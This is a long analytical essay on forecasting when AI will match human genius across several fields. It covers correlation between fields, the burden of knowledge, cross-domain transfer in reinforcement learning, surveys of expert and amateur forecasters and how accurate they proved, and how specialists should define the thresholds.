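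The public may not be able to tell how much AI is speeding up AI research. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, observes that Anthropic's public models alone could be read as a single jump, and that the faster trend appears only when unreleased models are included. Forecasters will therefore need more outside assessments like METR's, preferably with fewer redactions and at more than one company. If governments or companies deliberately slow development in 2027, the absence of an SAR will be weak evidence about how strong the loop would have been.

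## Going from one field to many

A forecaster who has estimated how fast AI will improve still has to decide whether it will reach genius in physics, biology and economics at about the same time. That decision can change the forecast date for reaching genius in many fields by more than a decade, even if the forecast date for each individual field stays the same.

### Ten fields with the same forecast

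Suppose a forecaster considers ten fields. For each one, they give a 50% chance that AI will reach genius within four years of December 2026, and a 90% chance within fourteen. A lognormal distribution, which is a bell curve over the logarithm of the waiting time, fits these numbers well because it has an early peak and a long tail. Its spread is:

σ = ln(14 ÷ 4) ÷ 1.28 = 0.98

The 1.28 is how many standard deviations above its middle a bell curve reaches 90%. Let F be the chance that AI has reached genius in a given field by a given date. If the ten fields are independent, the chances multiply:

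chance that at least one field has arrived = 1 − (1 − F)¹⁰

chance that all ten have arrived = F¹⁰

The first of these reaches 50% when F is 6.7%, which is 1.5 standard deviations below the middle. The second reaches 50% when F is 93.3%, which is 1.5 above it. The waiting times follow:

first field: 4 × e^(−1.5 × 0.98) ≈ 0.9 years, or eleven months

last field: 4 × e^(1.5 × 0.98) ≈ 17 years

If the ten fields are independent, the first arrives around November 2027 and the last in early 2044. If they move together perfectly, both dates are December 2030. Each field has an even chance of arriving within four years, so the chance that all ten do is about one in a thousand if they are independent and one in two if they move together perfectly.

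Real fields probably fall in between. The table gives the median waiting times for different correlations between the logarithms of the fields' arrival times.

| Correlation between fields | First field | All ten fields |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 11 months | 17.3 years |
| 0.5 | 1.4 years | 11.5 years |
| 0.8 | 2.0 years | 7.8 years |
| 1 | 4 years | 4 years |

Two people can therefore agree on the forecast for each field and still disagree by 13 years about all ten, because they assume different correlations between the fields. Forecasters rarely state the correlation they assume.

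The correlation between fields also determines how much news from one field, such as the mathematical proofs of 2026, should change a forecast for another, such as biology. If the forecaster learned that AI would reach genius in one field after one year instead of four, the median for any other field would become 4 × (1/4)^correlation years. That is four years at a correlation of 0, two years at 0.5 and one year at 1.

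### Why human polymaths became rare

Nobody alive has a record like von Neumann's. The economist Benjamin Jones explains this by what he calls the burden of knowledge. In the San Francisco Fed's *Benjamin F. Jones* (2026), the transcript of a talk, he quotes Einstein's complaint from 1932 that "the assimilative power of the human intellect is and remains strictly limited". The burden applies to people much more than to machines, so the lack of a living von Neumann may be weak evidence that genius in many fields is far harder for AI than genius in one.

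Jones (2008), in *The Burden of Knowledge and the "Death of the Renaissance Man"*, starts from the fact that inventors have to learn what others know before they can add to it. In his model, the knowledge behind an area such as aircraft design forms a circle of subjects, and each inventor chooses how much of the circle to cover:

amount to learn = breadth × depth

Depth grows as discoveries accumulate. An inventor who covers half the circle needs one partner to cover the rest. If the depth then doubles and people learn only 20% more, each person covers 0.5 × 1.2 ÷ 2 = 0.3 of the circle. A team then needs four people to cover all of it.

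Jones tested the idea on about 2.1 million US patents from 1975 to 1999. He found the ages of about 55,000 inventors by matching their names and zip codes to a public website that lists birthdays.

| Measure | Change |
|---|---|
| Inventors per patent | From 1.73 in 1975 to 2.33 in 1999 |
| Age at first patent | Up 0.66 years per decade |
| Chance that an inventor working alone switches fields between patents | Down about 6% per decade |
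| Age at which Nobel laureates did their great work | Up 5.8 years per century |

The combination is hard to explain in any other way, because people who studied longer should have become broader if the amount to learn had stayed the same. But the changes are slow. Under the finest classification of patents, inventors working alone still switched fields more than half the time, and the date of the work accounts for less than 3% of the variation in the laureates' ages.

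Scientists also have career incentives to specialize. *Scientific rewards for biomedical specialization are large and persistent* followed the same researchers over time and found that a one-standard-deviation rise in specialization went with about 25% more citations per paper. In his talk, Jones describes a related study by Hill and colleagues, in which scientists who moved further from their earlier work were less likely to have a big success. This penalty was steeper in the 2010s than in the 1970s. So some people who could have been polymaths may have had good career reasons to stay in one field.

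AI largely avoids this burden. Jones's argument depends on human knowledge being harder to pass on than physical capital, because every newborn has to learn from scratch. A trained model is more like physical capital, since its owner can copy everything it has learned. In 2008 Jones named faster transfer of knowledge as one possible solution, but thought human physiology would probably limit it. Jones (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development*, suggests that AI could overcome human creative limits by pooling knowledge from many fields. The rarity of human polymaths is therefore poor evidence that AI polymaths will be rare, though it also gives no reason to think that an AI with all that knowledge will achieve anything great.

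### Does training in one field help in another?

If skills transfer between fields, progress in one should bring progress in others. Cheng, Hao and colleagues tested this in *Revisiting Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning from A Cross-Domain Perspective* (2025), using models with 7 billion and 32 billion parameters. They trained each model by reinforcement learning on 3,000 examples from one of six domains, then tested it on all six. The domains were mathematics, coding, science, logic puzzles, reading tables, and predicting what a program will do without running it.

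The models improved at mathematics, coding and science even when the training examples came from other domains. In the remaining three domains, they improved mainly when trained on examples from the same domain. Cheng and colleagues think this is because the models had already been trained on a great deal of mathematics, code and science, so almost any reasoning training helped them use it. *When Domains Interact* (2026) found a similar pattern in a newer model with 4 billion parameters. Training on any of four domains raised its mathematics score, but training on other domains hardly changed its performance on logic and puzzles.

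Two findings give reason to doubt that genius will spread this way. Cheng and colleagues found that transfer was weakest on the hardest tasks, where training in other domains brought little or no gain. Training on hard problems in one domain can also go with worse results in another. They trained one model on mathematics problems of mixed difficulty and another mainly on hard ones. The second scored higher on a difficult mathematics competition (21.7% against 15.8%) but lower on a simple programming test (73.1% against 82.3%). *Can One Domain Help Others?* (2025) likewise found that mathematical training helped with puzzles but often made coding worse.

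*Breaking Barriers* (2025) offers a possible reason for the uneven transfer. It measured how much the mix of reasoning steps that models use differs between types of task, with zero meaning an identical mix. Mathematics and coding differed by 0.18, but coding and tasks that rely heavily on factual knowledge differed by 0.69. Larger models did not transfer their gains any better.

The most encouraging result for multi-field genius is that a model Cheng and colleagues trained on a mixture of all six domains did about as well in each as a model trained on that domain alone, and sometimes better. A person who divided a career among six fields would expect to lose a lot of depth in each. So far there is little sign of a burden of knowledge in machines, though these models were small, their training runs were short, and the group warns that domains could interfere with each other as more are added.

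### What correlated test scores can show

Models that do well on one test usually do well on others. *One Capability or Many?* (2026) cites an analysis of 591 models on twelve tests, in which the average correlation between tests was 0.73. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026) found that a single number per model accounts for 90% of the variation among 19 models on five benchmarks. Creativity tests show a similar pattern. In *AGC-Bench* (2026), one factor explains 81.5% of the variation among 83 models across six creative domains.

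Models that do well in one field don't always do well in another. In *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, scores for writing code and for hard general knowledge had a correlation of only 0.04, though few models had taken both tests. Epoch AI reports a second pattern beside general ability, strong coding with weak vision and mathematics, which is common in Claude models. The tests may also be less distinct than their names suggest. *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (2026) compared 53 models on 56 benchmarks and found that scores on tests of supposedly different abilities, such as reasoning and knowledge, often agreed as closely as scores on tests of the same ability. *The Price of Intelligence* (2026) concludes that the data leave open whether AI capability has one dimension or several.

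The table of waiting times requires the correlation between arrival dates in different fields. The 0.73 is unsuitable because it measures how scores in different fields correlate across models. If every new model beats the last at both geometry and cell biology, the two sets of scores will be almost perfectly correlated, but AI could still reach genius in geometry in 2028 and in cell biology in 2045. Checking whether fields run ahead of their forecasts in the same years would give better evidence.

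The best reason to expect the ten fields to advance together is that their progress has shared causes. The same companies train one general model for all ten fields, on the same chips. A chip shortage or a legal pause would delay every field, and a new training method could speed up most of them. AI taking over AI research would be another shared cause. Forecasts that TED-AI will soon follow the Superhuman AI Researcher depend on this cause, since TED-AI has to match top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks.

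### What could keep fields apart

AI improves fastest where a computer can check its answers. Reinforcement learning needs a reward for each attempt, and rewards are easier to get in some fields than in others. When Cheng and colleagues prepared their training data, they could check mathematics by comparing final answers and code by running it. For science they had to use another AI model as the judge. Because its verdicts were unreliable, they filtered the science questions more strictly, keeping 3,600 of 232,000, compared with 54,400 of about 162,000 in mathematics. Automatic checking also lets a trained model discard its failed attempts at real problems. Both advantages help explain why the landmark results of 2026 were in mathematics and theoretical computer science.

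Experiments are another obstacle, and their share of the work differs greatly between fields. As in AI research, the tasks that AI can't speed up limit the overall pace. Jones (2025) cites a study of hundreds of scientific and technical fields that found such bottlenecks in all of them. In his model, with bottlenecks of typical strength, AI would have to take over about half of human researchers' current tasks before a tenfold acceleration became possible, however well it did those tasks. He therefore expects enormous gains in pure mathematics and software but perhaps only modest ones in drug development and particle physics.

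His model describes the pace of a whole field, though, and an AI would need only a few great results to match a genius. It could find one in data that biologists already have. Waiting is harder to avoid when nobody has made the necessary observations, as with a treatment for aging whose effects have to be tracked for decades.

Some fields also have little written data. Much of what a good experimenter knows about getting results from an instrument never appears in a paper, and scholars of some ancient languages have only a few hundred short inscriptions. Scarce data and slow experiments don't always go together. Agrawal, McHale and Oettl (2026), in *AI in Science*, contrast biology, which is rich in data, with physics, which has few anomalies for a new theory to explain. Biology could therefore overtake physics even though its experiments are messier.

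*Evaluating Large Language Models in Scientific Discovery* (2025) compared AI's performance across four sciences with questions drawn from actual research projects.

| Science | Best score | Model |
|---|---|---|
| Materials | 0.75 | GPT-5 |
| Biology | 0.71 | Claude Opus 4.1 |
| Chemistry | 0.60 | Claude Sonnet 4.5 |
| Physics | 0.60 | GPT-5 |

GPT-5 scored 0.86 on GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions that aren't tied to a research project. These models are more than a year old, and the gaps between sciences may only reflect how hard each set of questions was. The last column is more useful because it shows that three different models held the four top scores. Genius in many fields has to come from one system, and anyone who collects the best AI result from each field is describing a system that doesn't exist.

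Most of these obstacles are reasons to forecast a later date for some fields, but they don't imply a low correlation between fields. Fields can speed up and slow down together even if one stays ten years behind. The correlation falls when a field has its own obstacle that may or may not be overcome. For example, cheap laboratory robots would help chemistry but not history.

A reasonable compromise is to sort the ten fields into two groups, those that need little more than thought and computing and those that depend on new experiments. Suppose the fields within a group arrive together and the two groups are independent. If the original forecast applies to both groups, the first to arrive does so after about 2.3 years and the other after 6.8. If the experimental group has a median of ten years instead of four, with the same σ, the figures become 3.3 and 12 years. The gap is still long, but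 it comes mostly from the later date for experimental fields and much less from the number of fields. Adding five more fields to either group would not change these figures, because all the fields in a group are assumed to arrive together.

### How many fields are "many"?

The number of fields required matters most when they are independent. With the original forecast for each field, the median dates are:

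| What counts as "many" | Waiting time | Date |
|---|---|---|
| Any two of the ten | 1.5 years | Mid-2028 |
| Any six | 4.5 years | Mid-2031 |
| Any nine | 10.5 years | Mid-2037 |
| All ten | 17.3 years | Early 2044 |

Going from nine fields to ten adds almost seven years, so a forecaster who says "every field" is mostly predicting the slowest one.

Two fields are too few unless they are far apart. Mathematics and theoretical computer science are separate departments at many universities, and in 2026 AI settled famous questions in both. If solving problems already posed counts as genius, and two neighboring fields count as many, one company's models may already have met the standard, though few people would call them the equal of Leibniz.

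Requiring all the sciences would be too strict, since von Neumann himself made no great discovery in chemistry or geology. A better definition would require three fields that establish their results in different ways: one by proof, one by experiment or observation, and one by the judgment of people who study society. This keeps the breadth that makes von Neumann remarkable without making the forecast depend on the last science AI masters.

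The arts would add a different kind of delay, because a program can't check whether a symphony is great and critics often take decades to agree. Tests such as those in *AGC-Bench* measure how creative a model's answers are, not whether it can write something that people will still want to hear in a century. Some listeners may also refuse to call any machine's work great art, whatever it sounds like, so a forecast that includes the arts depends partly on predicting people's taste.

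Success in politics depends even less on ability. Leibniz was a diplomat and von Neumann served on the US Atomic Energy Commission, but someone had to appoint them. An AI could have the judgment of a great statesman and never get to use it because no country would let it govern. It makes sense to leave politics out of the definition, or to forecast the quality of an AI's political advice instead.

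### A polymath and an expert in everything

AI may become expert in every field before it is a genius in several. *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides* (Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues, 2026) tested 41 language models on more than 6,000 kinds of work that can be done at least partly in text, and had experienced workers rate the answers. The share usable without edits ranged from 49.8% in legal work to 69.0% in the written side of installation, maintenance and repair. Across all fields, the workers rated 27% of answers as better than an average worker's. If the trend continues, Mertens and colleagues expect 78–91% of the best models' answers to meet that stricter standard by 2030.

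Such a system would be useful almost everywhere, yet it might never produce an idea that specialists remember. Historical polymaths were often the opposite, brilliant in some fields and ordinary in others. Thomas Young was a fairly ordinary English doctor whose practice had little success, but around 1800 he demonstrated that light behaves as a wave, and he later made some of the first progress in deciphering Egyptian hieroglyphs.

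Broad expertise might still lead to genius. Among 200 specialties there are 19,900 pairs, and for most pairs hardly anyone has mastered both. A system that is merely expert in all 200 could look for a method in one specialty that solves a problem in another. The disproof of Erdős's conjecture about distances applied algebraic number theory to geometry in this way. Jeannot expects language models to be good at such connections because they learn all disciplines at once, but lists interdisciplinary discovery at scale as "yet to be demonstrated".

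The Erdős case also joined two branches of mathematics, where connections are easy to check. Between immunology and materials science, for example, every promising connection would need its own experiment, and a system that proposed thousands would need the judgment to pick the few worth testing. Someone who thinks great ideas are mostly new combinations of old ones should expect multi-field genius soon after broad expertise, at least in fields where ideas are easy to test. Thomas Wolf's view that genius lies in asking new questions gives no reason to expect one to follow soon after the other.

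## Asking experts, and what is lost without them

Expert-free extrapolation means predicting when AI will reach a milestone by extending a curve, without consulting specialists in AI or in the field where it is supposed to match humans. The method takes little effort, anyone can check it, and it doesn't depend on a profession's hopes or fears. But the forecaster may not know what a great contribution to the field consists of, what drives progress in AI, or how to turn a hunch into sensible probabilities. Physicists and historians of science, for example, have thought harder than most forecasters about whether great ideas come from new combinations or new questions.

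### A good curve for the wrong event

FrontierMath is a set of mathematics problems of the kind that might take a PhD student several days, with answers that a program can check. According to Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?*, the best AI score was 2% when a forecasting survey opened around the end of 2024, and 40.7% a year later. A straight line through those scores would soon pass 100%, so a careful trend-follower would work with the odds instead:

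odds = score ÷ (1 − score)

The odds rose from 0.020 to 0.69 in that year, a factor of 34. Extending that trend requires no mathematics beyond logarithms. At the same pace, the odds would reach 9, or a score of 90%, in just under nine more months, in September 2026. Todd reports that AI had reached 94% by that month.

Suppose the same person had labeled the end of the curve "AI matches the great mathematicians". September 2026 would have been too late for the lenient definition of that milestone, which requires only that AI solve a famous problem chosen by people. AI arguably did this in May, when an OpenAI model disproved Erdős's conjecture about distances. September was too early for the strict definition, which requires AI to find the question too. The curve correctly predicted when FrontierMath would run out of hard questions, but a mathematician could have explained in January why the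 label didn't fit. Somebody already knows the answer to every FrontierMath problem, so a score of 100% shows only that AI can solve problems people have already solved.

Extending the curve also required knowledge of AI, because its starting point was in doubt. In the last days of 2024, OpenAI announced a score of 24% for o3, a model it had not yet released. If the curve starts at 24%, the odds only doubled in 2025, and the same method puts a score of 90% in the spring of 2029. Forecasters had to judge whether a company's own figure for an unreleased model belonged on the same line as the other scores. Those who couldn't judge that should have given both dates some weight, which takes skill with probabilities.

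### Two questions, 69 years apart

AI Impacts has surveyed AI researchers since 2016. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) describes its largest survey, from the fall of 2023. The 2,778 respondents had all published in one of six leading AI venues in the previous year. Half of them estimated how many years it would take for a milestone to have a 10%, a 50% and a 90% chance of having arrived. The other half estimated the probability that it would arrive within 10, 20 and usually 50 years. Grace and colleagues fitted a smooth curve to each person's three answers, then averaged the curves.

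They asked about the most general milestone in two ways:

| Milestone | Definition | 10% chance by | 50% chance by |
|---|---|---|---|
| High-level machine intelligence | Unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers | 2027 | 2047 |
| Full automation of labor | For any occupation, machines could be built to do it better and more cheaply than human workers | 2037 | 2116 |

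Occupations are made up of tasks, so a machine that beats people at every task should be able to do every job. Yet the second date is 69 years after the first. AI Impacts told both groups of respondents to consider what would be feasible, regardless of whether anyone would adopt it. The groups, of 1,714 and 774 people, were different, so the gap doesn't mean that individual researchers contradicted themselves. But a journalist's account of what AI researchers expect will depend on which group the journalist quotes.

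Grace and colleagues don't know what caused the gap, but they suggest several possibilities. Only the question about tasks told people to assume that science would continue without major disruption. People may have pictured physical work when thinking of occupations but not when thinking of tasks. They may also have overlooked the instruction about adoption, which is easy to do. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a report from the research organization RAND, describes full automation as requiring economic deployment, which the question had ruled out. Language models drafted most of that report, and the human reviewers missed the error.

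The most convincing explanation is the order of the questions. Before estimating a date for full automation, respondents estimated dates for truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers, and named an occupation they thought would be among the last to be automated. That would have made them think about the slowest case, whereas "every task" may have made them think of a typical one. The slowest case can come much later. In the earlier example of ten independent fields, each with a 50% chance of arriving within four years and a 90% chance within fourteen, the median wait for all ten was 17 years. Someone who asks experts about genius "in every field" should expect the same effect, and should probably ask them to name the hardest field first, because the date depends on it.

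### Asking for a year or for a probability

How a question is asked affects the answers, even when the milestone is the same. Adamczewski (2024), in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, went back to the raw answers from 2023. The table shows the medians.

| Milestone | Years until a 50% chance | Chance within a fixed period |
|---|---|---|
| Every task | 20 | 50% within 40 years |
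| Every occupation | 70 | 10% within 50 years |

For tasks, forecasts from researchers asked for a year reached even odds in 2043, while forecasts from those asked for a probability reached them in 2063. This is a framing effect, a change in the answer caused by the wording alone. Grace and colleagues also saw it in the earlier surveys. They don't know which form is more accurate, so they give both equal weight.

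A forecaster who polls physicists about Einstein will run into the same problem. A skeptic can answer zero to "What is the chance by 2035?", but answering "In what year will there be a 50% chance that AI has matched Einstein?" means assuming there is such a year. Evidence from 2023 suggests that the choice of question could move the result by 20 years, more than most disputes about AI progress would.

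The method of combining the answers also affects the result. When asked when there would be a 50% chance of automating every occupation, experts gave a mean answer of 784,000 years, because a few of them gave enormous numbers. A median isn't distorted by such answers. Adamczewski uses one, though he says he chose it only because it gives the same result whether one combines years or probabilities. He also treats tasks and occupations as two descriptions of one event and merges them, which gives a 20% chance by 2048, 50% by 2073 and 80% by 2103. He found that the press and other writers had reported the tasks result far more widely than the occupations result, so the familiar 2047 reflects only the tasks question, which produced the earlier date.

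His most useful suggestion is to show how far the experts disagree. For automation by 2048, the middle half of the experts gave probabilities from 1% to 60%. For occupations by the end of the century, one large group gave probabilities near 0% and another gave probabilities near 100%. An average of the two groups would match almost nobody's forecast, and readers would learn more from each group's reasons.

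### The famous problem that was due in 2054

The 2023 survey also covered 39 narrower tasks, and about 250 people answered for each. A task counted as feasible once one of the best-funded labs could get an AI to do it within a year if it chose to. Four of the tasks come close to requiring scientific genius.

| Task | Wait for a 50% chance | Year |
|---|---|---|
| Spend time in a virtual world, then write down the equations that govern it | 12 years | 2035 |
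| Research and write a high-quality machine-learning paper | 19 years | 2042 |
| Prove theorems that top mathematics journals would publish | 22 years | 2045 |
| Solve a long-standing open problem, such as a Millennium Prize Problem | 27 years | 2050 |

The last date is inconsistent with the 2047 forecast for every task. Solving open problems is one of those tasks, so machines can't beat people at all of them three years before they can solve open problems. Again, different people answered each question, but researchers with settled views about their field's future would not give such inconsistent answers.

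AI Impacts repeated the survey in December 2024 with 1,580 researchers. Its *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers* sums up their expectations as "uncertain, unsafe, and sooner than we thought". But Todd gives the new median for solving a famous open problem in mathematics as about 2054, four years later than in the previous survey. That difference may be noise, since each question got a few hundred answers. OpenAI's model solved the Navier–Stokes problem 21 months after the survey.

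A researcher who gave a median of 2054 might still have given 2026 a few percent chance. But an error of 28 years on a predicted wait of 30 is very large, and this was the part of the survey closest to single-field genius. The respondents were specialists in AI, not in number theory or fluid dynamics, and Grace and colleagues warn that AI researchers may lack general forecasting skill too. So the survey drew on only one of the three kinds of knowledge the question needed. Mathematicians might have done no better, since many would have known more about why the problems were hard, and that could have made them more pessimistic.

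### A panel with a monthly survey

The Forecasting Research Institute, whose experts give 2050 as their median year for AGI, tries to combine the three kinds. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) describes its panel, known as LEAP, of 339 experts, including highly cited computer scientists, economists, technical staff at leading AI companies and policy specialists. Superforecasters and members of the public answer the same questions. Most of the superforecasters qualified by finishing in the top 2% of a US government forecasting tournament. The surveys are monthly. In the first three, the median expert spent 44 minutes on each and gave written reasons.

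In 2025 the median expert gave a 60% chance that by 2040 AI would solve a Millennium Prize Problem or substantially help to solve one. A quarter of the experts put the chance above 81%, and another quarter put it below 30%. Those who gave low probabilities tended to point out that people had solved only one of the seven problems in 25 years. Those who gave high probabilities mostly ignored that record or said that AI made it irrelevant. AI met this criterion in September 2026.

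The panel underestimated the speed of progress, though giving a 60% chance to something that then happens is not in itself a mistake. If the chance had been the same every year, 60% by 2040 would mean about 6% a year, or roughly 13% by the end of 2027. Anyone who expected AI to keep improving should have given the early years an even lower chance. On FrontierMath, AI passed 90% in 2026. The median expert had forecast a score of 75% by 2030, and only 23% of the experts had expected 90% or more by then.

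Asking more experts would not have removed much of the uncertainty. Murphy and colleagues attribute 51% of the total variation in the forecasts to disagreement between experts and 49% to each expert's own uncertainty. A forecast from a single expert therefore depends heavily on which expert is asked, but even a perfect average of the panel leaves a wide range of dates.

Computer scientists, economists, and people in industry and policy gave similar forecasts. But when Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 leading researchers in August and September 2025 for *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, the academics were more skeptical of explosive growth than the staff of leading AI companies. The sample is small, but it is plausible that experts of all kinds agree about electricity use in 2030 and disagree about whether AI will speed up its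 own development, because only some of them have seen this tried.

### The spring of 2026

In the eighth LEAP survey, which ran from April 20 to May 11, 2026, experts and superforecasters expected AI to matter more by 2040 than they had nine months earlier. Superforecasters raised their expectations about twice as much as experts did. The Forecasting Research Institute also asked about METR's time horizon at 80% success, which was 1.5 hours when the survey opened.

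| Group | Median forecast for the end of 2026 | Median year for reaching eight hours |
|---|---|---|
| Experts | 3.4 hours | 2030 |
| Superforecasters | 3.5 hours | 2028 |
| Public | 3 hours | 2037 |

On May 8, with three days of the survey left, METR published a horizon of 3 hours and 6 minutes for Anthropic's Mythos model. Nearly all the progress the experts had expected by December had already happened.

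The two columns also imply a sharp slowdown. Going from 3.4 hours to eight takes about 1.2 doublings. If that lasts from the end of 2026 to the middle of 2030, each doubling takes nearly three years, instead of the seven months or less in METR's published trends. A fivefold drop in the growth rate, starting within months, needs a strong reason. Experts could have good reasons to expect some slowdown, such as a shortage of chips, and medians from two separate questions don't have to fit together exactly. Extending METR's slowest published trend from April's 1.5 hours would have given eight hours by the summer of 2027.

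### A question about other people's answers

One LEAP question went wrong in a way that matters for any poll on when AI might match Einstein. The institute described slow, moderate and rapid scenarios for AI progress up to 2030. It then asked panelists to forecast how the panel would classify progress in 2030, rather than asking directly how likely each scenario was. The average answers were 28% for slow and 23% for rapid, which the institute first reported as the experts' probabilities for the scenarios.

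Readers objected that the share of a panel expected to choose a scenario can differ from the probability of that scenario. Suppose an expert is certain that progress will be moderate but expects 20% of the panel to call it rapid. Read literally, the question requires this expert to answer 20% for rapid. A second expert, who sees a 20% chance of progress so fast that every member will call it rapid, should give the same answer. Their answers don't show that only the second expert thinks rapid progress is possible. According to comments on the Forecasting Research Institute's *Introducing LEAP*, the institute revised both the report and its announcement after the criticism.

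The correction fixed the description of the result, but nobody knows how many panelists took the question literally. If most of them gave their own probabilities instead, the original summary was roughly right.

The institute used a panel because no instrument can measure whether progress is rapid, so somebody has to judge it. The same is true of whether an AI has matched Einstein. The remedy is to ask experts for the probability of one definite verdict, for example, "What is the chance that, by the end of 2035, at least 11 of these 20 named physicists will agree that an AI has found a new principle as important as the equivalence principle?" An expert who is certain that only four of the 20 will agree would answer 0%, while one who sees a one-in-five chance that at least 11 will agree would answer 20%.

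### Who came closest

In October 2026, Todd compared forecasters' predictions with 18 months of actual AI progress. The public and superforecasters had underestimated it most, while AI experts had come closer but still expected slower progress. Only the leaders of AI companies had mostly been too optimistic, and only slightly. Todd found that a reader would have done well to expect whatever those leaders predicted for six months ahead to take six to 18 months.

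Todd graded himself as well, having joined LEAP in August 2025. These are the main comparisons he makes:

| Question | Forecast | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath score | Todd: 32% by the end of 2026 | 40% by the end of 2025, 94% by September 2026 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro, a test of competitive programming | Todd: 23% by the end of 2026 | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| METR horizon at 80% success | Most forecasters: 3 hours by the end of 2026. Todd: 6 hours | 3 hours by April 2026 |
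| Yearly revenue rate of OpenAI and Anthropic | Superforecasters: $90 billion by the end of 2026 | $100 billion by July 2026 |
| AI solves a Millennium Prize Problem | Todd: 7% chance by December 2027 | Done in September 2026 |

Todd expected faster progress on FrontierMath than most of the panel did, but AI still passed his forecast for 2026 and nearly reached his 2030 forecast of 97% before the end of 2026. He blames two errors. In early 2025 he couldn't tell whether the faster progress since 2024 would last, so he often guessed halfway between the old trend and the new one. He also misjudged the shape of the curve. A rise from 2% to 4% is about as big a step as one from 10% to 20%, because both roughly double the odds, but the first looks negligible on a chart of scores.

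The 7% arose because Todd thought there might be a wide gap between hard problems with known answers, like those in the FrontierMath benchmark, and problems that need a new insight. A good mathematician would have given the same warning, and the two kinds of problem do differ. But that difference doesn't show which kind AI will solve first, and the mistake was to assume that problems needing a new insight must come much later. AI disproved Erdős's conjecture before it had solved all the FrontierMath problems.

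### How much one good year proves

All these questions cover the same 18 months of fast AI progress, and one cause, the faster trend after 2024, affected most of the results. The questions are therefore closer to one test than to a dozen, and anyone who habitually predicted fast progress would have passed. In a period when progress stalled, the ranking might be reversed.

Todd's five formal forecasts are too few to show how well calibrated he is. In three cases the outcome fell inside the range he had given, and the other two forecasts were much too slow. If those were 80% ranges and the questions were independent, a well-calibrated forecaster would still get three or fewer out of five about a quarter of the time. Todd also chose which forecasts to compare, although he included his failures and one that may prove too high, a revenue rate of $225 billion by the end of 2026. He and most others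 were right to expect no large effects on employment or economic growth by now.

Company leaders see their own models months before anyone else does, which helps a great deal with a forecast for the next six months but hardly at all with one for 2040. They also need to attract investors and staff. Their good record is a reason to take their short-range forecasts seriously, with Todd's extra year added, but it is weak evidence that they know what would make a physicist Einstein's equal.

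Older and broader evidence doesn't favor either side. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* scored the 2022 forecasts of 169 people on AI, climate, nuclear war and pandemics. On the 38 questions with answers by mid-2025, superforecasters and subject experts were equally accurate overall. Sarma and colleagues are right that AGI forecasting lacks resolved forecasts, and no forecast of an Einstein-level theory in physics has come true or failed yet.

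### Amateurs who followed the trend

Around the start of 2025, 421 people forecast where AI would stand at the end of that year in a survey by Epoch AI. Most had found the survey through posts on X or a newsletter. About three-quarters claimed some experience in AI, but most of those had five years or less, so this was not an elite panel. Half of the respondents expected machines to outdo people at every task by 2030.

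| Measure | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath | 40% | 40.7% |
| SWE-bench Verified, repairs to real software | 88% | 80.9% |
| OSWorld, simple computer tasks | 60% | 72.6% |
| Cybench, cybersecurity challenges | 62% | 82% |
| Yearly revenue rate of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |

These people's median forecast for FrontierMath was almost exactly right. Months later, with better information, Todd forecast a lower score for a date a year further on, and the experts on LEAP did not expect 75% until 2030. Together with the METR forecasts, this suggests that specialists often predict the speed of progress less accurately than people who just extend the trend. The FrontierMath result is weak evidence, because one accurate median may be luck and forecasting one year ahead is easier than forecasting five. Experts know many reasons why progress might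 slow down, and they seem to lower their forecasts for each one.

In the same survey, forecasters who followed trends predicted test scores well but revenue badly, and revenue was the survey's closest measure of real-world impact. Epoch AI thinks this is partly because forecasters had less good data on such impacts to extrapolate. Trends may also be a poor guide to when AI will make a discovery that physicists accept, since that too is a real-world event and has no yearly score to extrapolate.

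A good short-range record doesn't identify the right long-range forecaster either. People in the survey who expected machines to outdo people at everything by 2030 predicted faster progress on the benchmarks than the rest, but they were no more accurate. Epoch AI also notes that someone can expect scores to rise quickly and still expect human-level AI to come late, because they give the scores less weight. Its example is Ege Erdil, who has argued that such AI is still decades away, a claim that a contest to predict benchmark scores can't settle.

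### What only specialists can supply

Forecasters who extrapolate trends still need experts to define the threshold AI must reach. In mathematics, experts did this in 2000, when the Clay Mathematics Institute chose the seven Millennium Prize Problems as the most important open questions. Anyone could tell that AI had solved one, so forecasters can use these problems without consulting specialists again. Physics has plenty of open questions but no comparable list with a prize and rules for awarding it. A forecaster who wants to predict when AI will produce an Einstein-level theory has to ask physicists to write such a list.

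Small details in a definition can move a date by years. *When will AI solve a Millennium Problem?* (2024), a question on the forecasting site Metaculus, had a median of December 2035, although with only 17 forecasters. The AI must work independently, and a peer-reviewed mathematics journal must publish its proof. Even a proof checked in Lean doesn't satisfy the second condition until a journal publishes it, so the forecast is partly about how fast journals work.

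Specialists get thresholds wrong too. Mathematicians treated solved problems as a sign of understanding until AI's proofs made that sign unreliable, as the 25 Fields medalists complained. The medalists were probably sincere, but a physicist could just as easily raise the standard every time a machine met it. Specialists should therefore commit to a threshold before they see the result and, where possible, judge the work without knowing whether a person or a machine produced it.

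Polling specialists about their own fields doesn't help if the question sets too low a bar. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Survey Finds 97.6% of Respondents Expect AI to Speed Discovery* (2026) describes a survey in which OpenAI asked 250 people to imagine an important discovery in their field that would take ten years without AI. Almost all of them thought AI would bring it sooner, but that could mean a month sooner or nine years sooner, and the company asking sells AI. It would be more useful to ask which discovery they had in mind and how they would recognize it.

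### Giving each question to the right people

A forecaster with a modest budget could do better than either a lone curve or a general poll by splitting the job up:

1. **Ask specialists in the field what counts.** A group of senior physicists, with a historian of physics, should write down the contribution that would qualify. They should list past results that would pass and some that would narrowly fail. Special relativity and Planck's formula without its explanation would make a good pair.
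2. **Have specialists and test designers choose the measure together.** They should state what a perfect score would show about the milestone, and what it would leave open.
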